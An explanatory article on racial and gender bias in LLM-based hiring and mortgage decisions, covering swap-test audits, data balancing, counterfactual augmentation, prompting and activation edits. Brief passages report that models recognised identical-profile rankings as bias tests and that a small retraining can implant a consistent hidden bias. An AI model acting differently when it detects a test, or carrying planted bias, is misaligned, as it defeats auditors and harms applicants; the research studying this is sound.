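Instead of training a model on their own records, lenders and employers can ask a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, to read an application and recommend a decision. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. The developer then adjusts it in post-training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

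The usual way of balancing data doesn't work for these models. Kamiran and Calders's weights require a group and a label for every record, and a web page has neither. These models also have no single outcome to balance, because the same model may screen nurses for one customer and assess mortgages for another. But the identity that links selection rates to base rates and error rates still holds for an LLM's yes/no decisions.

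### Two tests that can disagree

Most audits of LLMs use a swap test. Researchers change only the name, or the stated race or sex, in an application and see whether the model's answer changes, as in studies that sent employers fake résumés. The alternative is to compare selection rates across real applicants, whose files differ in many other ways.

A model can pass the swap test and still have a large selection gap. The lender's group-blind model would pass perfectly, because it never receives a name, but its gap is 18 points. The same happens in real mortgage lending. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Philadelphia Fed, finds that the government's race-blind underwriting software approves minority applicants less often than White applicants, who tend to have higher credit scores and to borrow less relative to their means.

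In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared selection rates for nine LLMs on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. They removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés and used each model's median score as the cut-off for selection. Across the models, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates.

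These ratios don't show whether the models were wrong about anyone, since the groups may have differed in how often candidates succeeded. The lowest ratios are also imprecise; GPT-4o's, for example, was 0.77, with a margin of error of 0.07. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did best in the comparison. They also pooled all the jobs, and pooling hid adverse impact in the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed.

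Conversely, *Bias in the Tails (2026)* describes LLM-written résumé summaries for which the differences between groups disappeared, but replacing the name still changed individual scores, mostly at the extremes.

A swap can also produce an implausible applicant. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly? (2026)* points out that where neighbourhoods are segregated, changing someone's race but not their postcode may create a combination that rarely appears in the data. It proposes instead comparing real people from different groups who have similar finances.

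### Hiring audits point in different directions

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked LLMs to write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. In many settings the models accepted White applicants more often than Hispanic ones, but the pattern varied with the wording of the request.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same swap test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job adverts, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. The models had to answer yes or no on whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

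The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they included only one model from before 2024.

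The gap between groups can be small even when names change many decisions. The name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The published gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the White one, so most of them cancelled out.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps by making the task more realistic. They used real résumés with swapped names, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. Without company details in the prompt, four open models had gaps of less than about 2 points. When the researchers added Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points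 in the same direction. Removing Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference.

Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates (for this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet). Race and sex never appeared in the written reasoning. Hiding names wouldn't have solved the problem either, because when the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges.

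Other audits of recent models found gaps in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs (2026)* tested six open models with differently worded job adverts. Assertive wording lowered female candidates' scores, and subtly exclusionary wording lowered non-White candidates' scores. These gaps came mainly from explicit labels of each candidate's group, which few real résumés contain. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening (2026)*, models picked White software engineers more often than equally qualified Black ones when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to choose.

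Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 pairs of names on 12 profiles in each field and asked the models for ratings, yes/no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points.

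This is good evidence that names alone had little effect in those prompts, which were short and lacked the company details that mattered in Karvonen and Marks's study. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out effects as large as those in an earlier study. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what a ranking of identical profiles was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they always ranked such profiles as ties. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of profiles that varied in quality, which the models called a bias test only 2% of the time.

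These studies used different models, résumés, signals of race and questions, so nobody can attribute their disagreement to any one of these differences. A published result in either direction may not apply to an employer's own prompt.

### Mortgage audits

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022, combining two stated races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Its approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, about the same effect as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. Seven other LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

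The gaps were smaller when the application only hinted at race, according to slides on the same study that Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) prepared for a January conference:

| Signal of race | Shortfall in approvals for Black applicants | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.06 points |

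The slides also report a comparison of real borrowers, using another 1,000 approved mortgages. When the researchers didn't state the borrowers' race, the LLM recommended rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers than for White ones. After they accounted for credit scores, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the difference fell to 0.06 points and was no longer significant. When they disclosed each borrower's race, the difference was 0.68 points before the same adjustments and 0.43 after them.

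So this LLM had two separate problems, because it reacted to race when told about it and its output also reflected differences in the borrowers' finances. Bowen and colleagues report that Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, which suggests that the reaction to race was an error. This is weak evidence, because the comparison has a margin of error of about 8 points either way and covers only people whose loans were approved.

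### Filtering and rewriting the pretraining text

Developers can filter prejudiced or abusive text out of pretraining data, but this can create new imbalances. *What Are They Filtering Out? (2025)* compared filters that use word lists and rules with filters that use trained classifiers, and every one removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. This finding doesn't show how a model trained on the remaining text would treat applicants. The survey also found that developers have largely lost interest in such filtering and turned to measures applied after pretraining.

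Developers can also add copies of sentences with the group swapped, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing (2018)* introduced it. In an example from *It's All in the Name (2019)*, the developer adds "the man cleaned the kitchen" to match "the woman cleaned the kitchen", so that cleaning appears equally often with both words in the training data. The method suits pretraining because a model that predicts words needs no outcome labels, so nobody has to decide how to label the new sentence.

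The swapping takes some care. "Her teacher was proud of her" has to become "his teacher was proud of him", but a sentence about Queen Elizabeth shouldn't turn her into a king. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI (2024)* notes that the extra copies lengthen training and that careless swaps produce nonsense, such as men with menopausal hot flushes.

The benefits may not extend beyond the swapped words. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models (2020)* tried the method on BERT, an early language model from Google. Gender bias fell on a test that used words such as "man" and "woman", but not on a matching test that used first names. Résumés contain first names, so the second test is closer to a hiring decision. Swapping is harder for race, because names, colleges and neighbourhoods don't come in neat pairs like "he" and "she".

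Even perfect swapping would only teach the model to treat identical files alike, as the lender's group-blind model already does.

### Fine-tuning on balanced examples

A lender can also fine-tune an LLM, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of the lender's own examples. The lender's loan records do have groups and labels, so it could reweight them as before, but it would face the same limits as with any other model.

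Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt takes less computation than fine-tuning. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning (2024)* varied the share of favourable labels among each group's examples, and also searched for instructions that would equalise predictions between groups. Some of the resulting instructions were to give men and women the favourable label equally often, which is demographic parity and has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

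Equal rates can also come from a model that has learned nothing useful. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML (2023)*, GPT-3.5 had clear gaps between groups on other data sets but almost none on the German credit data, where it rated nearly everyone a good risk.

### Balancing pictures and captions

Image-text models learn from pictures paired with captions. CLIP, a common design, scores how well any caption fits any picture, so users can sort photographs by any labels they type in. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models to test the effects of balancing the training data. The billion web pictures had no labels for gender or occupation, so the researchers inferred both from the images and captions. They then kept about 90% of the examples, chosen to even out the numbers of men and women and to remove the link between gender and occupation.

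They measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a tendency to label pictures "man" more readily than "woman", or the reverse, when nothing in the picture justifies it. Association bias is the difference in how strongly the model matches pictures of men and pictures of women to an occupation. It is the closest counterpart to a selection gap.

Balancing the training data reduced both representation bias and association bias. When the researchers also tried to break the link between gender and possible proxies, such as computers and briefcases, representation bias fell further but association bias got worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once. Switching to balanced data for the last 10% of training greatly changed representation bias, but association bias depended on how much of the whole training used balanced data. Fine-tuning a finished model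 on balanced pictures is therefore a weak remedy for association bias, the kind of bias that matters most for decisions.

Balancing made the models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching captions to them. It had removed many pictures of people, who appear rarely in the classification tests but often in the matching ones. When the researchers switched to a newer design, SigLIP, and discarded pictures with ill-fitting captions, balancing raised both scores, from 77.0% to 77.5% for classification on ImageNet and from 86.0% to 87.1% for finding the right caption.

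Researchers measured association bias in SigLIP by showing it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asking which was, for instance, the nurse. The table gives the difference in how often it chose each sex, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
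| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, the model still chose one sex about 65% of the time, down from 69%. Some of the remaining imbalance may come from mistakes in the inferred genders and occupations, and some from unlabelled content, an obstacle to balancing described earlier. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough, and recommend using it from the start of training alongside other methods.

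### Instructions and edits inside the model

The simplest change after pretraining is to instruct the model to avoid bias. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell by 60%. But Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps despite using four different versions of such an instruction.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations separately for texts about Black people and otherwise similar texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. While the model processed a résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. They did the same for gender. This usually cut the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less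 than 2.5. It also worked when the candidate's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, show why someone might want to look inside a model that passes the swap test. They gave three open models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Approval rates didn't depend on whether the name was typically Black or White, but the models' activations did. When they amplified that difference and added it back in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. Amplification that strong doesn't happen in ordinary use, but they also produced a consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of one model's parameters, so a lender that fine-tunes a model should repeat the swap test afterwards.

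Instructions and edits can stop a model from reacting to a name, which changes to the pretraining data haven't reliably done. They are much less suited to closing a gap between real applicants. In Bowen and colleagues' comparison of real borrowers, most of the 0.30-point difference that appeared without any mention of race came from credit scores, debts and loan sizes, which a model that ignored race completely would still use.
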